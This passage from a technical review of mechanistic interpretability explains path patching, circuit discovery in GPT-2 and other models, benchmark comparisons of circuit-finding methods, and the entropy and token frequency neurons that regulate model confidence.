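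The paper's own results suggest that the circuits are less independent than this. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second one's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing would give. Either the 96 shared connections are vital or the rest of the model interferes. There is evidence for the first explanation. Across 20 searches, the same 11 connections appeared in every circuit, while random sets of this size would almost never have even one in common. Those 11 connections alone gave over 90% accuracy.

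Three of the connections, which run from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, gave 86.7% accuracy. In the full model, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. So no single connection is indispensable, but this doesn't show that there is no common core.

The three-connection circuit also shows how part of a network can do a task in a way that the whole network does not. Its attention head is one of the two that, according to Zhang and Nanda, make the right name less likely in the intact model. In isolation, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably attends to all words equally and lowers a name's logit each time the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the logit for "John" would fall further and the circuit would choose "Mary". If so, the circuit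 gets the answer by counting names, and its accuracy is no evidence about how GPT-2 usually does the task.

Stricter tests also leave fewer alternative circuits. Chen and colleagues repeated their search with a different method, requiring circuits either to get the name task right or to reproduce the model's whole distribution over next tokens. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% under the first requirement and 34% under the second. Much of the variety therefore comes from how little the first requirement demands, although even a 34% overlap is far from identifying a unique circuit.

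### Redundancy as part of the mechanism

If patching a group of neurons changes the answer, the result is, in Yavuz's words, "an existence proof for *a* sufficient intervention". It doesn't show that the rest of the network contributed nothing, or that the model needed this group. One can reply that redundancy is itself a fact about the mechanism. If 12 neurons each add about 1 to a margin, the mechanism is their sum. Two separate sets of three neurons are then parts of one explanation, and it would be a mistake to report either as the whole. Shone and Dunlap describe factual recall this way, as the result of several paths that a researcher can interpret individually.

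This reply makes the objection measurable. Ablating neurons together can distinguish groups whose effects simply add up from groups whose members back each other up, and a completeness test checks a whole circuit for backups. An account of how many neurons contribute, how much each adds and which ones respond to the loss of others would predict the results of more interventions than a short list of sufficient neurons would.

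The reply is weaker against Méloux and colleagues' finding that different algorithms fit the same network equally well, because algorithms with different intermediate steps can't be combined into one explanation. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there were no new inputs on which the algorithms might have given different outputs. A language model accepts vastly more inputs, which gives researchers more chances to distinguish two explanations, but nobody can guarantee that an input that would do so exists. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic alternative, which is to accept more than one explanation and require only that each let people predict or control the model. By that standard, the Texas neurons already explain something, whether or not another group of neurons could have served as well.

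## What patching a single path shows

Suppose a researcher copies a higher activation into the imaginary verb neuron and the margin of "are" over "is" rises by 1. The neuron may have raised the logit of "are" directly, switched on a later neuron that raised it, or changed where a later attention head attends. Activation patching can't distinguish these cases, because everything downstream responds to the change. To test one route, the researcher has to change the neuron's signal along that route only.

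### Four runs of the model

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small does the name task, for example how it continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their replacement prompts used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice and there was no right answer. The method changes the signal from one component, the sender, to another, the receiver. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, set it out as four runs:

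1. Run the model on the replacement prompt and store every activation.
2. Do the same on the original prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its activation from the replacement prompt. Hold the components off the path at their values from run 2, let the receiver respond, and store its new value.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Insert the receiver's stored value, let everything after it respond, and read the logits.

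If the receiver is the logits, the third run already gives the answer. For the connection from A to B in the four-neuron network, the third run at x = 1 sets A to 0, which makes B output 1. In the fourth run, A outputs 1 again, B stays at 1, and the margin rises from 5 to 8.

Wang and colleagues used heads as senders, but a neuron is simpler, because it always writes along the same output vector. If its activations on the two prompts differ by Δa, the changed signal is Δa × w_out. What follows depends on the receiver:

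- **The logits.** The margin changes by Δa × w_out · (u_correct − u_alternative) / s, if the final normalisation stays fixed.
- **Another neuron.** Its pre-activation changes by Δa × (w_in · w_out) / s, and its nonlinearity determines how much of that gets through. A push of 1 switches on a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation was −0.5 but has no effect on one that was at −3.
- **An attention head.** A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position so far to decide where to attend, and then copies the values it finds there. The researcher chooses which of the three receives the changed signal.

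### Working back from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the logits, testing each head as a sender. They found three heads in late layers that strongly raise the margin of the right name and two that lower it. The three, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. Next they made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four earlier heads that reduce the name movers' attention to "John". Further rounds led to heads that detect the repetition of "John". The finished circuit has 26 heads, which together find the names, discount the repeated one and output the other.

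Path patching showed how the heads were connected, but the researchers needed other tests to find out what each head did. For example, to check that a name mover head copies names, they passed names through its weights. The input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The margin kept 87% of its value when everything outside the circuit was set to its mean. But when the researchers removed all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. These backups had contributed little in the intact model, so the first round of path patching did not reveal their importance. The researchers found them by repeating the procedure on the damaged model. The circuit was still incomplete with eight backups included. Removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model sometimes had very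 different effects, which differed by as much as 3.09, compared with a normal margin of 3.56.

Knowing the circuit made it possible to predict a failure. If GPT-2 discounts repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to favor "John" incorrectly. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence raised how often the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave a rate of 0.4%, so the increase was not caused by the extra sentence alone.

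Merullo and colleagues found nearly the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium. They also found that 25 of its 32 most important heads helped with a different task, naming the colour of one of three objects. The model was right only 49.6% of the time on this task, and the heads that should have steered it away from wrong answers were attending to all the colours. The researchers forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. Some of that gain is unsurprising, since the researchers used their knowledge of which answers were wrong. The better evidence is that the mover heads, which they had not directly altered, attended less to the wrong colours, as the circuit from the name task predicts.

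### What to hold fixed

In both studies, the researchers froze the other heads but let the MLPs and normalisation respond. A "direct" path between two heads may therefore run through any number of neurons. GPT-2 could still do the name task when any one MLP other than the first was removed, but it failed when all the later ones were removed together. Neurons therefore matter to the task in ways the 26-head circuit doesn't explain.

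This choice can determine whether a neuron appears to have any effect. Neuron A's effect on the margin at x = 1 is −3 if B is frozen and 0 if B can respond, as later MLPs could in these experiments. A paper could report either number as A's "direct effect". Letting the normalisation respond adds another hidden route.

Arora and colleagues freeze much more when they estimate the strength of connections between neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, because they use the same simplified slopes that they use to score neurons. Freezing the normalisation, attention weights and gate sigmoids makes the strengths add up from layer to layer, but it leaves out every path through which a neuron changes where a head attends. It also underestimates connections to neurons that are off. If a gate's input is −5, its sigmoid is about 0.007, so with the sigmoid frozen, raising the input by 6 appears to raise the gate's output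 by 0.04. In the real network, the sigmoid rises too, and the output rises by 0.76.

The choice of replacement input matters as much here as in activation patching. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Sending a noisy version of the input to one head lowered this rate to 82.5%, and sending it to another head lowered it to 83.9%. Sending these heads the same sentence with a different number left the rate at about 88%. They suspect that the heads help recognise that a number comes before the hyphen, which is true of both sentences. If so, the noisy input is the right choice for studying how the model comes to predict a number, and the sentence with a different number is the right choice for studying how it selects which one.

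### Testing a whole set of paths

As with the four-neuron network, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test a list of important paths by changing the input to all the others. They measure

unexplained effect = average of |original output − output with the other paths changed|

share explained = 1 − unexplained effect / effect of changing all the paths under study

They applied this to induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence the way it went before. In the standard account for a two-layer model without MLPs, a head marks each token with the one before it, and later heads use that mark to find what followed last time. This account was correct but incomplete, as its paths explained only 28.2% of what the later heads did. Adding paths that let the heads use several recent tokens brought the figure to 55.2%. The researchers then examined the remaining errors and found that one head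 also makes words more likely simply because they have appeared before. Including paths for this effect raised the figure to 73.5%.

The vertical bars in the formula keep changes in opposite directions from cancelling out. Suppose changing the supposedly unimportant paths raises the margin by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average margin stays the same, so a researcher who averages first will conclude that the hypothesis is perfect. Taking the absolute value of each change before averaging gives an unexplained effect of 2. The 87% figure for the name circuit compares two averages, so it is open to this problem, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out.

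Gated neurons make such cancellation likely. Suppose a researcher swaps activations between plural and singular prompts in both directions, and always measures "are" minus "is" for the imaginary verb neuron. Half the effects will be negative and half positive, so their average could be zero. Measuring the correct verb minus the wrong one avoids this.

Cancellation is sometimes useful, though. To study how a model determines which of two animals is bigger, researchers can include the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger". A part of the model that only makes common animal names more likely as answers will help on one version and hurt on the other, so averaging first removes its effect from the result.

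Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also stress that their test measures whether a set of paths is sufficient. If the output is a majority vote of identical components, any majority of them passes the test perfectly, and the test gives no reason to include the rest.

### Paths that interact, and too many of them

Effects along separate paths need not add up to the total effect. Suppose a neuron N outputs 1, two later neurons P and Q each copy it, and a third neuron computes R = ReLU(P + Q − 1) and adds its output to the margin. R then outputs 1. Setting N to 0 along only the path through P lowers R to 0 and the margin by 1, and so does setting it to 0 along only the path through Q. Changing both paths also lowers the margin by only 1, because R is already 0 when either input is 0. The separate effects sum to −2, but the total effect is −1.

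Patching a connection also tests more than one path. If a researcher changes what neuron P sends to R, R's new output goes to everything that reads it, by every later route. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate one complete path from input to output by passing on only the change at each step. To remove the path through components a, b and c, they calculate

change in a = −(a's output)

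change in b = b(its input + change in a) − b(its input)

change in c = c(its input + change in b) − c(its input)

and add the last change to the final residual stream. No other component receives any of these changes.

Nobody can patch every path. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of 12 heads in a layer or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths through 12 layers, even without counting queries, keys and values separately. Counting each neuron separately raises the number to about 10⁵⁵. There are far fewer connections than paths. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 11,467 connections between the heads and MLP blocks of Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small has about 620 million connections between single neurons at each position,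 which is too many to patch one by one but few enough to estimate the effect of each.

Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its effect is large enough. They assume a complete path contributes no more than the partial path it extends. This assumption fails in the four-neuron network. At x = 1, B outputs 0, so removing its output has no effect and the search drops every path through B. But removing the path from x through A and B would switch B on and raise the margin by 3. On the name task in GPT-2, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in the circuit Wang and colleagues had found, but only 47.6% of its connections.

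### Scoring connections or components

If paths are too numerous, the practical choice is between ranking components and ranking the connections between them. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares such methods on four tasks. Each method ranks the parts of a model, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top-ranked parts, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them. Everything outside a circuit gets its activation from a contrasting prompt. The benchmark then averages over circuit sizes in two ways:

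performance = average faithfulness

distance = average of |1 − faithfulness|

Faithfulness is the share of the model's margin for the right answer that a circuit recovers. It can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out parts that reduce that margin. High performance means that a method finds parts that increase the margin, and a distance near 0 means that its circuits behave like the model.

The next table compares a gradient-based estimate applied to connections with the same estimate applied to components. The distances come from *MIB*, and the performance scores come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

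| Task and model | Distance, connections | Distance, components | Performance, connections | Performance, components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.76 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.19 | 2.08 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma 2 2B | 0.06 | 0.29 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.87 |

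(The two scores must come from different circuits, since an average faithfulness of 1.85 implies a distance of at least 0.85.)

Ranking connections gave the smaller distance on every task. Ranking components gave higher performance on the multiple-choice questions in two models, so it can be the better way to find parts that help. Part of the gap in distance arises because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing connections, even if the task uses only one. That is reasonable for finding routes, but less so for making a short list of neurons to read. The benchmark also uses "neuron" for any single dimension of a hidden vector, even when the vector has no privileged basis, so its results don't establish which approach suits MLP neurons.

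More surprisingly, patching each connection exactly did not reliably beat estimating its effect. On the name task, exact patching had a distance of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where the best estimates reached 0.01. In a small model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked a true connection above a false one only 28% of the time, worse than random scores (44%) and far worse than the best estimate (81%). *MIB* suggests that exact patching did poorly because it is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and because the effect of changing one connection may not predict the effect of changing many together, as in the example with P and Q.

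Later entries to the benchmark improved on these results. Arad and colleagues report that averaging several methods raised performance on the name task in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team got closer to the full model in several cases by dropping connections that help on some examples and hurt on others. Brunello and colleagues' search over complete paths did very well in GPT-2, with a distance of 0.02, but poorly in Qwen-2.5, where its distance was 0.57 and random scores gave 0.72. They think the search covered too few of the larger model's paths.

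Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that when connections are ranked separately, the top-ranked ones may not form a working route. On a task of copying a repeated sequence, they compared the gradient-based ranking with ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one by one and removes those whose removal barely changes the output. In models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits chosen by the ranking recovered 2–15% of the original accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. These results don't necessarily contradict the benchmark, which measures margins rather than right answers and includes much larger circuits in its average.

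They also found that many researchers test their circuits too leniently, because the usual evaluation leaves all of a component's outgoing connections intact if the circuit contains any one of them. Keeping only the selected connections lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The selected connections also varied between runs. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits extracted from fresh samples of the same kind of text shared only about 39% of their combined connections, although such circuits did the task about equally well. A connection's absence from a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

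Most of this work treats a whole MLP as one part, a limitation that *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) attributes to connection-based methods in general. *CircuitKIT* (2026) selected individual neurons for the name task in Llama-3.2-1B. The circuit got a perfect score in a patching test but recovered only 24% of the margin when the researchers set everything outside it to zero. A circuit of whole components recovered 35%, so selecting individual neurons lowered recovery somewhat, but the choice of test made a much larger difference.

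### What the signal means

Path patching shows that one component affects another through a particular connection, but not what information the connection carries. Wang and colleagues knew that four heads steered the name movers away from "John". Those heads might have been sending the name itself or its position as the fourth word. Either would have produced the same result, because the replacement prompts removed both kinds of information at once.

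To separate them, the researchers built prompts that changed the name, its position or both, and copied the four heads' outputs from those prompts. With the original signals the margin was 3.55. Reversing the position signal alone lowered it to −0.99, and reversing the name signal alone lowered it only to 1.77. A simple sum fits all the combinations they tried fairly well:

margin ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

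Here each signal is 1 when original and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when random. The heads send both signals, but position matters more. This experiment patched the heads' whole output rather than one path, because heads of the same type affect one another. The choice of prompts made the experiment informative. A researcher could study a connection from the verb neuron in the same way, by patching it with activations from prompts that change only the subject's number or only the nearest noun's.

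Finding out what function a receiver computes also takes a separate experiment. When P and Q are both 1, the neuron R = ReLU(P + Q − 1) responds to a change in P exactly as a neuron that computes ReLU(P) would, so patching the path from P can't distinguish a neuron that needs both inputs from one that ignores Q. Recording the receiver's activation for all four combinations of P and Q set to 0 or 1 would distinguish them, without any measurement at the logits.

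## Neurons studied by several methods at once

Each method leaves something open, so studies that apply several of them to the same neurons are especially useful. The three best documented cases concern versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the newest of the other models in these studies is from 2024. In two of the cases, reading the weights and intervening gave matching answers. In the third, the answers seemed to contradict each other, and the mechanism turned out to explain why.

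### The neuron that predicts "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, but a language model has to output the article first. Miller and Neo (2023), in *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, asked how GPT-2 Large makes this choice. Their prompt first described someone climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When "lemon" replaced "apple", it preferred "a".

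Miller and Neo applied the logit lens after each layer and found that the margin of "an" over "a" jumps at the MLP in layer 31. They then copied activations from the apple prompt into the lemon run, first for whole layers and then for each neuron in that MLP. Copying neuron 892 alone closed 50% of the gap between the prompts and copying the whole MLP closed 49%, so the layer's other neurons added nothing on balance.

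The neuron's output vector is consistent with this result, since its dot product with the unembedding column for "an" is far higher than any other neuron's. The vector also promotes other tokens, including variants such as "An". Because the patching used a single pair of prompts, Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text to check whether the finding held beyond fruit trees. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the top prediction. The prompts for patching had been hard to find because the model rarely predicts "an", which was the top prediction only 1,500 times in text that contains it 12,000 times.

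Miller and Neo multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the neuron's input weights and found that the signal starts to build up around layer 16, with no single layer responsible for it. They identified the neuron that writes "an" but not how the model predicts that a word starting with a vowel is coming. They also didn't ablate the neuron, and the model might still predict "an" without it, since several other neurons have fairly high dot products with "an".

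Searching the weights for similar neurons gave mixed results. A neuron in layer 28 was the best match for "though", but its activation correlated poorly with that prediction because it also promotes "however". Miller and Neo got cleaner results by requiring the neuron and the token to be each other's best match. In each of the five most exclusive pairs, activation correlated strongly with prediction. The vocabulary channels of Avrahamy and colleagues are better suited to neurons that promote a group of words. For example, one channel in a Gemma-2-2B-it neuron covers "wasn't", "didn't" and similar words.

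### Neurons that jointly compute "greater than"

The "an" neuron has a simple job that a single output vector can do. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task that no single neuron can do. GPT-2 small has to continue sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 makes sense. The score is

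score = total probability of years after the start year − total probability of the other years

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 such sentences. Hanna and colleagues used the same sentences for path patching, but with 01 as the start year. A component that receives this input should favour every year after 01, including many that are wrong for the original sentence.

They first patched the direct connection from each attention head and MLP to the logits. The last four MLPs, numbered 8 to 11, and one head had the largest effects. They then compared each MLP's direct route with its routes through later MLPs:

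| MLP | Fall in performance, direct route patched | Fall in performance, indirect routes patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is in the last layer, so its only route to the logits is direct. Hanna and colleagues chose MLP 10 for closer study, patched the direct path from each of its 3,072 neurons to the logits, and found that most had almost no effect.

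To see what the important neurons write, they calculated how much each one adds to the logit of every end year, for every start year:

contribution = activation for this start year × (w_out · u_end year)

The first factor depends only on the start year, and the second only on the end year. A single neuron can therefore apply its fixed preference among end years more or less strongly, but it can't move the cutoff from 32 to 65 when the start year changes. Several neurons together can move the cutoff in steps, and more neurons would make the steps finer. For example, one neuron might raise all years after 30 and be active when the start year is at least 30, and another might do the same with 60. For a start year of 32, only the first is active, so the cutoff is at 30. For 65, both are active, so the years after 60 get the largest boost.

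The real neurons are less regular. The fourth most important one promotes later years whatever the start year. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the others. The tenth lowers the scores of all end years when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century, when few end years are correct. The top ten together produce a rough version of "greater than", and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

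### How far weights and direct effects agree

These patterns come from multiplying by the unembedding, which ignores the final normalisation. Hanna and colleagues therefore checked them by path patching the top three neurons and recording the change in every year's logit. The patterns were essentially the same and differed only in magnitude. Patching the top ten neurons together gave the same result as adding their separate effects.

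Much of this agreement follows from the algebra. For a given start year, the two calculations are

reading = a × (w_out · u)

patching ≈ (a − a₀₁) × (w_out · u) / s

Here a₀₁ is the neuron's activation on the sentence with 01, and s is the number the normalisation divides by. Reading and patching both multiply the same list of preferences among end years by a single number, so if patching hardly changes s, they must agree on which end years the neuron favours. They could still have disagreed about which start years matter. For instance, a neuron equally active on all sentences, including the ones with 01, would have a strong pattern when read and none when patched. The check rules out this problem for the top neurons and shows that the normalisation did not distort their patterns.

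The evidence on what drives the neurons is less consistent. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the two main directions of variation in the MLPs' input, the start years lay in order along a curve, which would be convenient for comparing numbers. But removing those directions had little effect on performance. Removing all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The ordering may therefore be incidental, or the model may also represent the year in another form.

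The wider circuit did help explain an error. When GPT-2 is given the year an event ended and has to predict the year it started, it should choose an earlier year, but it chooses a later one. Hanna and colleagues found that it was using the same circuit.

### A replication with learned features

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied the same task with a cross-layer transcoder, which learns sparse features from the input of each MLP and uses them to predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The transcoder had 589,824 features, 16 times the number of neurons in GPT-2 small. The researchers selected the features that most influenced the top predictions for one sentence whose start year was 11, then recorded them for about 100 start years.

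Some features resemble the neurons. One in layer 8 favours end years after 12, especially after 60, whatever the start year, so it promotes 62 even when the war began in 90. Goodfire presents this as a contrast with the earlier results, although the fourth neuron in MLP 10 behaves similarly. Other features are much narrower. One is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and favours end years from about 10 to 30, which looks more like an entry in a look-up table than a comparison. The most surprising feature promotes even numbers after odd start years. In ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons".

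These differences may partly reflect the method. The researchers chose features using one sentence, which favours features that suit a start year of 11, and they picked the examples they described by hand. They also calculated the features' contributions without ablating or patching any of them. The replication therefore shows that learned features give a plausible second description of the task, but not which description better predicts the effects of interventions.

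### Entropy neurons

In the greater-than task, ignoring the final normalisation changed only the size of the effects. For the entropy neurons in GPT-2's last layer, it hides most of the effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, started from an oddity in the weights. These neurons have unusually long output vectors, yet the vectors barely favour any token over another. The measure is

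LogitVar = variance over all tokens of (w_out · u_token) / (|w_out| × |u_token|)

Variance is the right measure because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A low LogitVar therefore means the neuron has little direct influence on the prediction. But training penalises large weights, so a long vector with no function should have shrunk. An earlier study had guessed that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream.

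Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its mean on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured

total effect = average of |loss after ablation − original loss|

direct effect = the same, with the final normalisation's scale held at its original value

share through the scale = 1 − direct effect / total effect

In a comparison of six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the same model, the total and direct effects of the random neurons did not differ significantly. The total effect of the entropy neurons was much larger than their direct effect, which for some of them was only a small fraction of the total. The entropy neurons therefore affect the output mainly by changing the number that normalisation divides by.

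A long vector can do this without changing the logits directly because the unembedding matrix barely passes on some directions in the residual stream. A singular value decomposition of the matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions and how strongly the matrix passes on each one. In GPT-2 small, the strengths drop almost to zero from about the 755th of the 768 directions. A large vector in these roughly a dozen directions therefore hardly affects the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into them.

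Suppose the final stream has a length of 4 and gives two tokens logits of 10 and 8. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The stream's length becomes 5, so the normalisation divides by 25% more and the logits become 8 and 6.4. The first token is still the model's top choice, but it falls from 7.4 times as probable as the second to about 5 times, so the model is less confident.

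No single measurement would have been enough to find this mechanism. From the weights alone, the neurons look either useless or mysterious. Direct logit attribution, which treats the normalisation scale as fixed, assigns them almost no effect. Ablation shows that they affect the loss, but so do many neurons with quite different functions. Freezing the scale shows that the neurons act through it, but the decomposition of the unembedding is needed to explain why their direct effect is so small.

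### What the entropy neurons respond to

The formula for total effect uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a neuron helps. To find out, Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of neuron 2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons, at its mean. Loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose much more where it had been confidently wrong. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, slightly raising loss on easy tokens but preventing large losses on others.

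The neuron is especially active on repeated text, where the model becomes very confident. When the researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens and limited the neuron's activation during the repetition, the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. On natural text with short repeated phrases, entropy fell by up to 20%.

To find what activates the neuron, the researchers took attention heads that continue repeated sequences and disabled them by making them attend only to the first token. Disabling the most important head lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing that head's output with its average output on repeated text lowered the activation only to about 8. The head therefore mostly gives the neuron a general signal that text is repeating, not information about particular tokens. This signal isn't enough on its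 own, though, because adding the same average output when a passage first appeared had little effect.

Disabling the heads makes entropy neurons that become more active on repeated text less active, even though the heads' direct contributions to these neurons were often negative, and became more so during repetition. Other components must therefore turn the negative signal into a positive one. The connections alone would have suggested that the heads reduce the neurons' activity. The MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and a head in the last layer have strong direct contributions and are likely candidates for reversing the signal, but Stolfo and colleagues did not test these routes.

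### Token frequency neurons

The same study found another group of neurons whose effect on confidence is hard to predict from weights. When a language model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move towards the general frequency of each token in text. Stolfo and colleagues defined a direction for this in the logits:

v = log frequency of each token − average log frequency

"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" ablated last-layer neurons in Pythia-410M twice, once normally and once while restoring the logits' original component along the direction that represents token frequency. For some neurons, restoring this component removed much of the ablation's effect on loss. The paper calls these token frequency neurons.

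One of them, number 417, lowers common tokens and raises rare ones. Ablation showed that when the neuron is active, predictions are less confident and closer to the general token frequencies, although its output vector suggests it should push them away from those frequencies. The researchers explain that the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, so lowering them brings the distribution nearer to the true frequencies. The output vector correctly showed what the neuron writes, but the neuron's effect depended on what the rest of the model had already written.

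### Which method answered which question

For the three main cases, the next table gives the method behind the answer to each of the five questions about a neuron.

| Question | "an" neuron | Greater-than neurons | Entropy neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives it? | Input weights: a signal that builds up over many layers | Path patching: heads that carry the start year, and earlier MLPs (for the whole layer only) | Disabling heads: a general sign of repetition, mostly by indirect routes |
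| What does it compute? | Recorded activations: higher where the model predicts "an" | Recorded activations: a different response to the start year in each neuron | Recorded activations: a marked change on repeated text in four of the six |
| What does it write? | Output weights: "an" and its variants | Output weights: a fixed preference among end years | Output weights: directions that hardly reach the logits |
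| What uses it? | Not tested | Path patching: mainly the logits, partly MLP 11 (for the whole layer only) | Freezing the scale: the final normalisation |
| How much does the output depend on it? | Activation patching: half the gap on one pair of prompts | Path patching: noticeably for a few neurons, hardly at all for most | Mean ablation: a real effect on loss, mostly through the scale |

The answers about what the neurons compute are the weakest, because they only describe when a neuron is active. Nobody derived the neuron's response from its input weights, as researchers had done for curve neurons. The answers about output are also hard to compare, because some are reported as a share of a margin, others as a change in probability or a change in loss.

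### Removing the normalisation itself

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues later tested the explanation of entropy neurons more directly in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the varying scale in every normalisation step of GPT-2 with a constant, changing one step at a time while continuing to train the model, because changing them all at once ruins it. The resulting models predict text nearly as well as the originals.

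If entropy neurons work through the final scale, they should have no effect in a model without normalisation. The researchers found the same three leading entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing normalisation. Setting any of them to its mean increased the original model's loss but had no effect in the modified model. Removing normalisation necessarily eliminated the route through the scale, but the experiment also showed that no other effect on loss remained and that the neurons had not acquired a new function during the extra training.

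In a control copy of GPT-2 Medium that received the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation, the neurons' effects also shrank, though they did not vanish. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to their training settings. The models without normalisation were also overconfident, as expected if they had lost a mechanism for lowering confidence. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. But removing normalisation affected every layer, and the researchers think that losing these neurons is only part of the reason for the overconfidence.

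The same models can be used to measure the error in direct logit attribution. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, attribution differed from the effect of subtracting a head's output by an average of 49% of that effect. Without normalisation, the difference was zero. The 49% error is compatible with the close agreement that Hanna and colleagues found, because a change of scale multiplies all logits by the same factor, which can greatly alter the logit of one correct token while leaving the pattern across tokens intact. Gradient-based estimates of patching were no more accurate without normalisation, so most of their error must come from other nonlinearities.

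The two papers also define "direct effect" differently. Baroni and colleagues measure it with the final normalisation free to change, while Stolfo and colleagues hold the normalisation fixed. An entropy neuron would have a large direct effect by the first definition and a small one by the second.

### Entropy neurons in other models

Stolfo and colleagues found that the scale accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout may be one reason for the difference, since a version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had more directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero than a version trained without it.

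Two papers from 2025 used the weights to identify entropy neurons and examined what else they do. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) set these neurons to their mean activations in several models, using prompts that contradicted what the model learned in training. The models switched between the two sources of knowledge more than when the researchers ablated 100 random sets of neurons. The random sets are a good control, but the result is surprising if entropy neurons only change confidence, because rescaling all the logits leaves their order almost unchanged. If the models always output their top choice, at least some of the selected neurons must also affect particular answers.

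*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which is known to change their confidence. It identified entropy neurons by selecting the ten with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors. The two versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. The weights alone don't support such a strong conclusion, because a neuron with an unchanged output vector can still be active more often or more strongly after training. Recording the neurons' activations in both versions would show whether this happens.

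### Different interventions on the same neurons in 2026

Few studies of newer models have combined this many methods on a single neuron, but Yavuz compared several interventions on the same groups of neurons. Zeroing neuron 692 in layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B had the largest effect on each of his ten questions about capitals, even after he swapped the order of the options. This neuron belongs to the group whose activations hardly vary between questions, so its consistent effect does not show that it recognises capitals.

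For the two-step questions, he also selected a second group of neurons by the effect of zeroing them rather than patching them. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing this group made the answer begin with the intermediate step on six of 11 questions, compared with nine for patching. The model with zeroed neurons answered "France" to a question about the *Mona Lisa* whose answer is Italy and whose intermediate step is Leonardo. Unlike patching, zeroing mostly suppressed the right answer. Across the three models, it typically lowered the right answer's logit by 5.4 and raised the intermediate step's by 2.7, but in Qwen the rise was only 0.5.

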